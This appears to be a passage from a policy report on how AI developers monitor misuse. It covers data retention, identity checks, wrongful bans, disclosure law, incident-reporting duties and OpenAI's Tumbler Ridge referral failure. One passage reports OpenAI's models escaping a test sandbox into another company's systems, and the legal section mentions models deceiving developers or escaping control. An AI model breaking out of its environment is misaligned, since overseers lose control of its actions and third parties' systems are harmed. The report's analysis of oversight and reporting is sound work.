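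The compromise suits a bank whose key has been stolen, because the bank wants to catch the thief. It would work badly if the customer were a front for the offender, who would then receive the warning, so a lot depends on how carefully Anthropic vets these customers. In the meantime, eligible customers may use the Fable models with no retention. Anthropic's *Covered Models* still offered this option after the release of Fable 5.2 on 9 November, but said that Anthropic's enforcement systems apply to all traffic and that Anthropic may withdraw the option in response to misuse.

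OpenAI chose to keep zero data retention and change its monitoring. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated systems that look for patterns across related requests and report only the type and severity of the activity to OpenAI's staff. Staff can act on these reports but can't read the content, even after a flag, unless the customer shares it. An investigator who can't see the requests will struggle to tell an authorised security test from a real attack, and will have to judge an appeal on evidence the customer selected.

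OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention from a particular customer if it reasonably needs to in order to investigate or prevent severe risks. It promises to notify the customer in writing first. This is fair to an honest business, but an offender who gets the notice can leave before retention begins. Withdrawal also does not recover earlier requests.

### Identity checks

An identity check makes fake accounts harder to create in bulk. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* limits each person to verifying one account or organisation, so an operator who wants 5,000 verified accounts needs the documents of 5,000 people. In an earlier version of its help page on identity verification, Anthropic estimated that an honest user would typically need less than five minutes.

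Determined offenders can still get past identity checks. Some use keys stolen from customers who may have passed every check. One Russian-speaking criminal in Anthropic's September report got automated accounts past identity checks at exchanges and marketplaces, and tricked real people into completing other checks on the criminal's behalf. MiniMax ran its own relay through a shell company that had no obvious link to it and might well have passed a check of its business documents. Identity checks are therefore most useful against cheap accounts opened in bulk, and they also give investigators another detail for linking accounts.

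OpenAI and Anthropic verify the identity of only some users. OpenAI's programme began in April 2025, and Singh's *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models* described it as a condition for organisations that wanted certain new models. OpenAI now asks for identity verification, business verification or both, depending on the product. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, users may be asked to verify their identity when they access certain capabilities, or as part of routine integrity checks or other safety and compliance measures. Individuals need a physical government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number.

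Someone who fails OpenAI's check keeps whatever access they already had. Anthropic may demand a check after signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. OpenAI's approach does less harm to people who fail because of a damaged passport or a poor camera, but Anthropic's makes more sense when the company already suspects the account.

The checks also reduce users' privacy. Persona, an outside identity-checking company, holds the documents and selfies that Anthropic's users submit, and Anthropic can view them when reviewing an appeal. Anthropic says it doesn't use them to train models. A leak would do lasting damage because people can't change their faces the way they can change a password. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* reports that privacy advocates object to AI platforms collecting identity data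 from millions of people, and that Anthropic hasn't disclosed what share of its users it checks.

Other users lose access altogether. In October 2026, Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) collected complaints from people who said Anthropic had banned them immediately after they uploaded a Russian passport. One was a paying subscriber in New Zealand, where Anthropic offers Claude, and others lived in Georgia and Armenia. Anthropic's regional policy listed countries and did not mention citizenship. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reported that Anthropic said the checks were for security and compliance but had not publicly addressed these complaints.

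These reports come from the users themselves, who can't know what triggered their bans. But if Anthropic did treat the passports as evidence of location, the evidence was poor, since a passport shows citizenship, not where someone lives. Meduza reported that the bans hit people abroad who had no residence permit, which would fit this explanation.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* reports that some Chinese passport holders lost their accounts after verification while others kept them. Under the policy in force since 12 November, Anthropic also excludes overseas companies controlled from unsupported regions. Enforcing this rule requires ownership records as well as a photograph of a passport.

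### Wrongly banned customers

On 17 April 2026, Anthropic cut off more than 60 accounts at Belo, an Argentine financial technology company. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) reports that the notice cited a breach of the usage policy without specifying the rule, and that Belo could respond only through a Google form. Belo's chief executive complained publicly on X. Access was restored after 15 hours, and the suspension was apparently a false positive. According to OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026), a database entry with an AI-written summary, Anthropic's automated safeguards caused the mistake. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether the appeal or the publicity led it to restore the accounts.

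An employee of an agricultural technology company, alpinisme, described a similar case in *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*. About 70 colleagues woke up to suspension emails. Each email offered a form for a personal appeal, so the writer first assumed the ban was individual and tried to remember what might have caused it. Anthropic had not warned the company's administrators, and a day later the company was still waiting for an answer. In *I was banned from Claude for scaffolding a CLAUDE.md file*, hugodaniel, a paying individual, described losing access during a coding session and suspected that setting up an instruction file for Claude was the cause. That guess may be wrong, but Anthropic's notice did little to explain the ban.

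OpenAI's customers have complained as well. In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a long-time user described passing the document check but still being refused access to the advanced models, without being given a reason or a second attempt. OpenAI tells users that staff cannot manually override verification results and that it will not give further details of a decision. Some verification processes allow an appeal.

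Anthropic directs people who think it has wrongly banned them to an appeal form, and has warned that replies are slower than normal because of a recent launch and more email. Developers should expect more bans and appeals around a launch and have extra reviewers ready. Anthropic's explanations have also become vaguer. An earlier version of its help page on verification listed four possible reasons for a ban after verification, including an unsupported location and being under 18, but the current version mentions only repeated violations of its policy or terms.

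A detailed explanation of a ban would help an offender avoid the next one, but developers could name the rule without revealing how they detected the breach. A notice saying "We believe you are in an unsupported country" would let the subscriber in New Zealand send proof of residence, and a relay operator would learn almost nothing new from it.

The Belo and agricultural company cases also show the danger of acting against linked accounts together. This method could have caught both Alibaba pools at once, but it can also shut down an innocent company if the software misreads one signal. Before banning an established business customer, a developer could require a person to approve the ban and contact an administrator, unless an attack is under way. Anthropic already warns some API customers when harmful activity across their account passes certain thresholds.

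### How long the systems take to build

AI developers haven't published engineering schedules for these systems, so the estimates below are rough. They are based on launch dates, the hiring times discussed earlier, and experience in the payments industry.

| Part | Estimated lead time | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Logs for ordinary customers | 1 to 2 months | Changing the storage, then waiting for 30 days of records |
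| Monitoring for zero-retention customers | 6 months or more | Contracts, customers' own storage, cloud companies |
| Links between accounts | 4 to 12 months | Collecting confirmed cases and testing for false matches |
| Decision records and cut-off everywhere | 2 to 6 months | Connecting every product and agreeing terms with cloud companies |
| Identity checks | 1 to 3 months | Contract with a checking company, notice to users |
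| Appeals | Days for a form, about 8 months for new staff | Hiring and training |

The dates are clearest for monitoring zero-retention customers. Anthropic began requiring retention on 9 June 2026, and five months later it was still offering a temporary exemption while it phased in the version that lets customers hold the data. When OpenAI announced its alternative in August, it was already testing the system with early customers and planned to begin the rollout in September.

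Account linking is slow to build because the software needs confirmed examples of fraud to learn from. Payment companies have the same problem, since cardholders generally have about 120 days to dispute a charge and a fraud team may wait months to learn which purchases were fraudulent. Anthropic publicly disclosed the distillation networks on 23 February 2026. It strengthened its classifiers against them three and a half months later, alongside the launch of Fable 5 on 9 June, and a developer starting from nothing should expect to take longer.

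Identity checks are faster to set up because a developer can buy them. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality when the US government barred foreigners from its newest models in June 2026. Within days, Techzine reported that a revised privacy policy would allow identity checks on consumer plans from 8 July. The policy change took about a month at most, although Anthropic would still have to carry out the checks it permits.

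Money and outside specialists can speed up most of this work, but they can't recover logs that a developer never kept. Suppose a company discovers a month after a release that its model can help people break into power grids, and its engineers write a classifier within a week to detect this use. If the company has stored the month's conversations, it can run the classifier over them and find everyone who has already used the ability. Otherwise, it can search only new conversations. Payment and login records may still show who had an account, and victims may find traces in their own networks, but neither source shows what a user asked the model to do. Customers may have copies of their conversations, but those who misused the model are unlikely to hand them over.

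Keeping logs for thirty days can also be too short for an investigation. When Anthropic finished investigating the espionage campaign of September 2025, the spies' first requests would have been at most 24 days old. If detection had taken a week longer, logs of the earliest requests could have been deleted before the investigation ended. Anthropic exempts data under a safety investigation from automatic deletion. Investigators at any developer need the power to stop deletion for a suspect account, and every account linked to it, in the first hour of a case.

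## Settling what the law allows and requires

Once investigators have saved a suspect's conversations, they need to know who may read them and whom the company may tell about them. American law leaves a developer largely free to read and keep what its users type, but limits what the developer can share. European law regulates reading, keeping and sharing. A developer can settle most of these questions with a few months of legal work, though some depend on courts and legislatures.

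### Passing on conversations in the United States

The main American statute is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. The Act doesn't stop a provider from reading messages stored on its own service. But under the text in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records* (2010), a company that runs such a service for the public may not knowingly disclose the contents of a stored message to anyone else, including victims, other companies and the police, unless an exception applies. "Contents" includes information about what a message means, so sharing a summary can also break the rule.

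The Act treats account records, such as a name or a login time, differently. Under the Act, a developer can give these records to another company, including a rival developer, but needs a legal demand or an exception before giving them to the FBI or any other part of the government.

The emergency exception matters most for severe misuse. A provider may give contents to a government body if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. An earlier version required a reasonable belief in an "immediate" danger, according to the amendment notes on Counsel Stack, a legal database, but Congress removed that wording in 2002. The change helps a developer that finds someone trying to grow a dangerous virus, because the danger may be weeks away while the police need the information now. The exception permits disclosure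 but doesn't require it, so the developer still has to set its own threshold for a referral.

Most hacking and fraud doesn't endanger anyone's life. To report it, a developer can rely on the user's consent or on an exception for protecting the provider's own rights or property, but neither fits every case. The safest course is often to tell the police that an account is worth investigating, without describing the conversations, and let them get a warrant for the rest. Even this needs a lawyer's approval, because the account holder's name is a protected record.

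It is also uncertain whether the Act covers chatbots at all. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* found no reported decision that squarely addresses one-on-one conversations with a chatbot. The Stanford legal scholar Pfefferkorn (2026) argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that the Act does cover them. Courts have treated search queries and website forms as communications for more than 20 years, even though a computer is at the other end. A federal agent also cited the Act when applying for a warrant to OpenAI, though Pfefferkorn admits the agent may have copied the wording from a template. The lawyers on a panel summarised in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* agreed that the Act probably covers many chatbots, but warned that its outdated definitions could lead a court to rule otherwise.

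In July 2024, a California appeals court held that the Stored Communications Act's limits on disclosure did not cover Snap and Meta, because the companies also used their customers' content for their own business purposes. *Privacy Protections of the Stored Communications Act Gutted by California Court* (Pell and Salgado, 2024) argued that the ruling upset a decades-old understanding of the law. The state's supreme court later agreed to review the decision. An AI developer that trains models on its users' conversations would be in much the same position as Snap and Meta.

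If the Act didn't apply, a developer could warn victims more freely but would find it harder to resist demands for a user's chats from someone suing that user. I think a developer should write its procedures as if the Act applied. Wrongly withholding a conversation for a day while a lawyer looks for an exception is usually a less serious mistake than wrongly disclosing thousands, because users can sue for at least $1,000 each. When lives are at risk, the emergency exception already allows the developer to disclose conversations immediately.

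### Keeping searches independent of the police

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government and usually requires the police to get a warrant, but it doesn't bind private companies. If a developer searches its own systems for its own reasons and lawfully hands over what it finds, prosecutors can generally use the evidence. If it searches on the government's behalf, a court may treat the search as the government's and exclude the results. To decide whose search it was, courts generally ask whether the authorities knew about and encouraged it, and whether the company had its own reasons for searching.

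A federal appeals court applied this rule in *United States v. Ackerman* in 2016. AOL's software had matched one image attached to an email to known child abuse material, so AOL forwarded the email to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such reports. An NCMEC analyst opened the email and all four attachments. The court held that NCMEC, formally a private nonprofit, was a governmental body or a government agent, and that the analyst had conducted a search. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), another appeals court objected to a police officer opening files that Google's software had matched but no Google employee had viewed. Other appeals courts have accepted similar evidence.

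A developer should record why it opened each investigation and which material its staff read. It can accept a tip from an agency and decide for itself whether its rules justify a search. But if the FBI names a user and asks the developer to read that user's chats and report back every week, the developer should ask for a warrant.

A government agency can ask a provider to preserve data for 90 days while it seeks the necessary legal order. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received seven such requests, two demands for the content of conversations, 20 demands for other account data, and no emergency requests. These figures cover only government requests, not any referrals Anthropic made on its own initiative, but they suggest that a developer can't wait for the police to ask.

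Courts are also extending constitutional protection to more of the data that companies hold. In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held that police carried out a search when they got a suspect's phone location data from Google, as Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records* explains. Fenwick's *Supreme Court Reinforces Privacy Protections* predicts that the decision will probably apply to similarly sensitive records, and chats often contain more private information than a map of someone's movements. If courts protect chats more firmly, a case may depend more on the developer having acted independently.

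### Monitoring and disclosure in Europe

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal ground for each use of personal data. The law also applies to American developers that offer services to people in the EU. For monitoring misuse, the most suitable ground is usually "legitimate interests". The developer has to name a genuine interest, such as keeping criminals off its service, show that it needs the data for that, and weigh the interest against the user's rights. Using a classifier to check every request and showing staff only the flagged ones is easier to defend than letting staff browse conversations.

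The same ground can support a referral, since the GDPR's preamble describes reporting a possible crime to the authorities in individual cases as a legitimate interest. But in a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that a private company can't, in principle, use this ground to collect data for police purposes unrelated to its own business. A developer can therefore look for abuse of its service and report what it finds, but shouldn't build a general archive for the police. A duty to disclose under another European law provides a separate ground, as does the need to protect someone's life.

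Investigators need further justification to handle particularly sensitive data, including data about health and political opinions, and long conversations often contain both. The GDPR also restricts the handling of data about criminal offences, which makes a shared list of suspected offenders risky. A request from an American agency doesn't by itself justify sending European data to the United States. European counsel should review typical cases in advance, including one in which the FBI needs a German user's conversation within the hour.

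Large-scale monitoring will usually require a data protection impact assessment, which is a written study of the risks to users and how the company will reduce them. If serious risks remain, the company has to consult the regulator before it starts monitoring.

The EU's Digital Services Act has separate rules for online platforms and for companies that host users' content. Hosts must tell the authorities about certain threats to life. It is unclear how far these rules apply to private chats. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) treats only some aspects of Claude.ai as covered.

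### What the contracts need to contain

Contracts can't override these laws, but a developer without the right terms may break its own promises when it investigates. In its consumer terms and privacy notice, it should tell users that software and staff may examine their conversations for misuse, how long it keeps those conversations, and when it may disclose them. The terms should also allow it to suspend linked accounts, immediately if necessary. A user who agrees to general terms hasn't given valid consent under the GDPR, so the developer still needs one of the grounds described above.

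Business contracts need more work. Under the GDPR, a developer that handles data for a business customer is usually a "processor" and may use the data only as the customer instructs. If the customer hasn't authorised safety monitoring, the developer may have no right to do it. The contract should authorise the monitoring or make the developer separately responsible for data it uses to investigate misuse. It should also let investigators suspend the normal deletion schedule.

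Business contracts often require the developer to keep a customer's inputs secret, and these confidentiality clauses are easy to overlook. Suppose a criminal steals a software company's API key and uses it to attack a hospital. If the company's contract has no exception for warning victims, the developer's lawyers may have to negotiate with the company while the attack continues. Contracts should allow such warnings wherever the law does.

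A business may also serve thousands of people through one account. The developer can require it to send a pseudonymous code for each person, so that investigators can block one offender without cutting off everyone else. The business would keep the names behind the codes and have to identify an offender when the law allowed it. Each side needs a contact who answers at night, and they need to agree on how long the business has to respond, perhaps four hours, before the developer may suspend the whole account.

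The contract with a cloud company should also specify who answers a warrant and who may call the police. Otherwise each company may assume that the other has done it.

### Sharing with other companies

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives American companies their clearest protection when they warn each other about hackers. It covers sharing with the government and among companies, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Act allows companies to share "cyber threat indicators and defensive measures" despite other laws, which would include the Stored Communications Act. According to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*, participants also get limits on liability, exemption from public-records requests, and protection against losing legal privilege. Before sharing, they must remove personal information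 they know is not directly related to the threat.

As of 5 December 2026, the Act is due to expire on 11 December. Congress let it lapse on 30 September 2025 and revived it on 12 November (Morrison Foerster, *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?*). It has since passed further short renewals. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine wrote in *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) that such lapses and renewals make it hard for companies to plan.

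*Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reported on 2 November that 35 business groups had asked Congress to include a ten-year extension of the law in the annual defence bill. Only the House version of the bill included one. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, wants any long renewal to restrict the government's cybersecurity agency, which he accuses of having threatened free speech.

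A lapse doesn't make sharing illegal. Mondaq's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* explains that the liability protection stops applying to new exchanges. Companies would again have to check each disclosure against the Stored Communications Act and other laws. A developer should decide now what it would still share without the Act's protection, because it may have less than a week.

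Even while the Act is in force, it covers only some misuse of AI. It defines a cybersecurity threat as an action that may harm the security of an information system or the data on it. The address of a server used in a break-in clearly qualifies as an indicator of such a threat, but a propaganda campaign, a romance scam or a question about growing a virus generally doesn't. The definition also excludes actions that merely break a consumer service's terms, so a developer can't treat every breach of its rules as a cyber threat. The wording of a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards is a harder case, because the Act covers methods of defeating security controls but Congress had computer networks in mind.

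Antitrust law limits what competitors can do together. The 2015 Act exempts exchanges of threat information, but doesn't permit boycotts or the exchange of customer lists and prices. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of technical threat data was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The risk arises when developers agree on what to do about a customer. If OpenAI tells Anthropic that a certain account sent malware, Anthropic can investigate and reach its own decision. If the two companies agree that neither will serve that customer, they may be organising a boycott. A sharing agreement should therefore let each company decide for itself whom to ban, and keep sales staff out of the exchange.

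### Duties to report incidents

Three sets of rules require AI developers to report certain serious incidents.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Deadline | Does misuse by a user count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Only if a catastrophic risk has led to actual harm |
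| New York's RAISE Act | Starts on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that an incident has occurred; 24 hours for imminent danger | Same as California |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Duty since 2 August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | Yes, if the model's involvement led to serious harm |

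The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Two involve death or injury, either after someone tampers with or steals a model's weights or after the developer loses control of the model. Another is a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The remaining kind is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true, and misuse by a customer will normally fall under it. A risk is catastrophic if the model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

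Few cases of misuse meet this definition. The espionage campaign of September 2025 took place before SB 53 came into force, but it probably wouldn't have qualified anyway, because human operators approved each phase and nobody has reported deaths or damage on that scale. If a developer bans a user who is still planning a biological attack, the user has caused no harm, so SB 53 requires no report. The 24-hour deadline doesn't change this, because it applies only to critical safety incidents. The developer can still tell the police under the emergency exception.

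A very different case arose in July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. Nobody had misused a product, but the case shows how much harm can fall below the law's reporting threshold. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had contacted law enforcement and other authorities.

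California's simple reporting form asks for the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) runs the confidential portal for these reports, available through its page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The office's first anonymised summary is due on 1 January 2027 and may contain very little.

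New York defines an incident in nearly the same way, but its deadline is much shorter. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explained in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) that the deadline runs from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. An investigation as long as the one into the espionage campaign could end a week after the deadline, so the developer would have to file a preliminary report and amend it later. Fines start at $1 million for a first violation and can reach $3 million for later ones.

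The European rules cover more misuse. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, including those to which a model contributed indirectly. The code of practice, published in July 2025, adds the deadlines in the table, which are counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved. An attack like the espionage campaign could well count as a serious cybersecurity breach. The code is voluntary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it, and Meta declined. Companies that don't sign still have to comply with the Act. Under all of these rules, a foiled plot that hurt nobody will usually go unreported.

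The state laws may not last in their present form. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they considered too burdensome. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) describes a bill drafted by a Democrat and a Republican in Congress that would create a national framework instead. Developers still have to prepare for New York's deadline, which is less than four weeks away.

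### Reporting child sexual abuse material

The American system for reporting child sexual abuse material is much more developed. A provider that learns of apparent abuse material on its service must use a standard form, the CyberTipline, to report it to a single organisation, NCMEC, which passes reports to the police. The Stored Communications Act allows these reports, and another statute protects a provider from most lawsuits over them unless it acts recklessly or maliciously. The law doesn't require providers to search for the material, which reduces the risk that a court will treat those that search voluntarily as agents of the government.

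Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) shows how quickly a developer's use of this channel can grow. The company made 613 reports in the first half of 2025, 5,005 in the second half, and 15,079 in the first half of 2026. Of the 2026 reports, 12,614 came from hash matching, which compares an uploaded image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. Another 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for new material, and 193 concerned grooming, trafficking and similar dangers to children. These categories don't account for the remaining 254. The rise could reflect more users, better detection or more abuse, but the totals don't show which.

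NCMEC received more than 36 million reports in 2023. Researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory found in 2024 that police forces were overwhelmed by the number of reports and often couldn't tell which to pursue first, partly because companies left important fields empty.

OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) makes similar complaints about incomplete and duplicate reports. It recommends one report per user or incident instead of one per file, with account details, times, the likely country, and enough of the conversation to make its meaning clear. A person should review worrying signals before the company reports them. The report should also state whether AI seems to have made the image, since investigators may otherwise spend weeks searching for a child who doesn't exist.

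OpenAI also wants legal protection for companies that test in good faith whether their models can produce such material. OpenAI would benefit from this protection, but the law does have a gap. It protects companies that report illegal images, but a company that deliberately tries to produce one for a safety test may be committing a crime.

This channel took decades to build, even though almost everyone agreed that the crime should be reported. NCMEC opened in 1984 and launched the CyberTipline in 1998, the year Congress first required providers to report. Ten years later, in 2008, Congress rewrote the duty and the legal protections, creating the basic statute used today. In 2024 it extended the duty to enticement and trafficking, and lengthened the time that providers must preserve reported material from 90 days to a year.

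### How long the legal work takes

Developers haven't published timetables for this work, so most of these figures are estimates. A developer can rewrite its consumer terms and privacy notice and notify users in one or two months, judging by how quickly Anthropic changed its policy on identity checks. Changing business contracts probably takes three to 12 months, because large customers negotiate and some won't accept new terms until they renew. An agreement with a cloud company could take just as long, because that company decides when to sign.

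A data protection impact assessment might take one to three months. If the developer has to consult a European regulator, the regulator has eight weeks to respond and can add six more, so the whole process could take as long as six months. A simple agreement to share threat information with another developer might take two to six months, mostly because the two legal departments have to agree on confidentiality, antitrust limits and what happens if the 2015 Act lapses.

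New law takes longer, and no developer controls the schedule. FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) shows that SB 53 became law less than nine months after its introduction in January 2025, and it took effect three months later. But it was the senator's second attempt, after Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier bill in 2024. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law will take effect about a year and a half after that. Congress began debating a forerunner of the 2015 sharing act in 2011.

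A developer that discovers a dangerous capability today could change its consumer terms before the next release and have outside lawyers draft emergency procedures within days. But it would have to work with existing disclosure laws and the contracts its business customers and cloud partners had already signed.

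## Deciding when to report a user to the police

A developer's own threshold for a referral largely determines which dangerous users the police hear about. In the best-known failure of such a threshold, OpenAI banned a user in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Canada, without telling the police, and about eight months later she carried out a school shooting.

### What happened at Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a user's ChatGPT account. The reason was "gun violence activity and planning", according to a lawsuit quoted in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). OpenAI's staff read the conversations to decide whether she had broken the rules and whether the police needed to know. The company banned the account but did not report her to the police.

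On 10 February 2026 the user, then 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five pupils aged 12 and 13 and an education assistant before killing herself. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026), 27 other people were injured.

OpenAI learned of her second ChatGPT account only after the police released her name. The company's system for detecting banned users who come back had missed her. OpenAI then told the police about the second account too.

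The conversations are not public. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, said he hadn't asked what was in them because he didn't want to compromise the police investigation. Outsiders therefore can't judge how clear the warning was. They also can't know what a referral would have achieved. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* reports that the authorities had dealt with the shooter several times before the attack and had detained her under the Mental Health Act more than once. A report from OpenAI might have told them little new, or it might have changed their assessment.

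### What OpenAI admits and what the plaintiffs allege

OpenAI admits that it flagged the account, had a person review it, banned it and did not refer it to the police. It also confirmed to CP24 that staff had considered telling the police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence on 26 February that staff, based on what they could see at the time, "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met the threshold. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised to the town in a letter dated 23 April for not alerting the police.

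The dispute is about who made the decision and why. The Wall Street Journal reported in February that about a dozen employees had reviewed the account, that some wanted to contact the Canadian police, and that the company's leaders decided against it.

The plaintiffs in 30 lawsuits filed on 2 September 2026 allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended reporting it to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. They say the global affairs team, which handles public relations and politics, overruled the investigators. One complaint alleges that the head of that team, Chris Lehane, or someone under him made the decision and that Altman approved it. It alleges this "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something they believe but can't yet prove from direct knowledge.

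Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond that it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original decision. Kwon said the investigators and the legal department report to him, and denied that public relations had played any part. In the quoted statement, he didn't say whether the investigators had recommended a referral. They may have, and someone other than Lehane may have rejected the recommendation.

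Courts may eventually obtain the internal records. *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*, a column on the case by the South Korean lawyer 정 (2026), advises companies to settle beforehand who makes the final decision and on what criteria, and to keep the reasons and approvals in a form that nobody can alter later. Following this advice takes little effort. A developer could also require anyone who overrules an investigator's recommendation to write down why, and let the investigator ask for a second opinion the same day.

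### What OpenAI changed, and when

O'Leary's letter came 16 days after the attack and two days after OpenAI's representatives met Canadian ministers. Some of the changes it describes were already under way.

| Change | When OpenAI made it | What it required |
|---|---|---|
| Outside experts help refine the referral criteria | "Several months" before 26 February 2026 | Contracts with specialists |
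| A user no longer has to state a target, means and timing | By 26 February 2026; exact date unpublished | A new written rule and training |
| Mental health and behavioural experts help with hard cases | By 26 February 2026; exact date unpublished | Experts available at short notice |
| Direct contact with Canadian police | Promised on 26 February, in place by 25 April 2026 | Agreement with the police |
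| Better detection of returning users | Promised on 26 February 2026; no completion date | Engineering |
| Regular checks of the automated systems' thresholds | Promised on 26 February 2026; no completion date | Staff time and test cases |

Most of these measures needed no new technology. When OpenAI banned the account, ChatGPT had been public for about two and a half years, plenty of time to write better criteria and find a contact at the RCMP. Turki (2026) reported in *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter* that the police channel existed by 25 April, so it took OpenAI two months at most. Detecting returning users is different, because even a well-funded system will miss some people.

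O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it were discovered under the new rules. The company was working on those rules several months before her letter, so it may have relaxed its criteria while the attack could still have been prevented. She doesn't mention any search of earlier cases in the letter. Whenever a developer lowers its threshold, it should review the banned accounts that narrowly missed the old one. To do that, it needs to keep the conversations, as OpenAI apparently did in this case, and a list of the cases in which staff discussed a referral. The list might contain only a few dozen names.

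The ban also made the user harder to monitor. While a dangerous person keeps using an account, the developer can see whether their plans are becoming more concrete. Once the account is closed, the developer sees nothing unless it catches the person coming back. Leaving the account open would be hard to defend if the model might help with the attack. But a developer that bans someone for planning violence without telling the police loses its best source of information just as it decides to rely on its own judgement. It could at least keep the case open, give top priority to any sign of a new account, and have a second person review the decision after a month.

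### The procedure OpenAI published

OpenAI published an outline of its procedure on 28 April 2026, ten months after the ban. If the first reviewer of a flag sees signs of serious real-world harm, staff investigate further and assess the risk with what OpenAI calls "structured criteria". The company notifies the police when it finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

An earlier OpenAI post, quoted by CP24, had said only that the company "may" refer a case involving an imminent threat of serious physical harm. The newer wording commits OpenAI to referring any case that meets the threshold.

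But the current rules still use the word "imminent", which is hard to reconcile with Tumbler Ridge. The attack came about eight months after the flagged conversations, yet OpenAI says these rules would have led to a referral. The company must therefore be reading the word loosely, or giving more weight to other signs, such as how seriously the user seems to mean it. OpenAI hasn't published the structured criteria that would show which. It has a reason to keep some details private, because a person planning an attack could learn what to leave out. It could still publish the general factors and a few invented examples of cases it would and wouldn't refer.

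The outline also omits several things that somebody copying it would need:

- who approves a referral, and who decides when the reviewers disagree
- how many hours may pass between the flag and the call to the police
- which police force receives a report about a user abroad
- how much of the conversation goes with the report.

Neither Anthropic nor Google appears to have published a procedure for violent threats comparable to OpenAI's. Anthropic's transparency figures also leave out its referrals, so an outsider can't tell whether it would have reported the Tumbler Ridge account. Critics can quote OpenAI's threshold because OpenAI published it, and this may discourage other companies from doing the same.

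OpenAI has also been adding steps that don't involve the police. Since July 2026 it has notified parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account for breaking its rules on violence. At the end of October it announced that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically if someone is fixating on violence, and that the company may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. These steps do much less harm than a police visit when the company is wrong, but they could push a dangerous user towards a model that nobody monitors.

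### How many users OpenAI reports

OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, or a little over two a day. O'Leary had said the service had hundreds of millions of users, so OpenAI reported at most about one user in a million that quarter.

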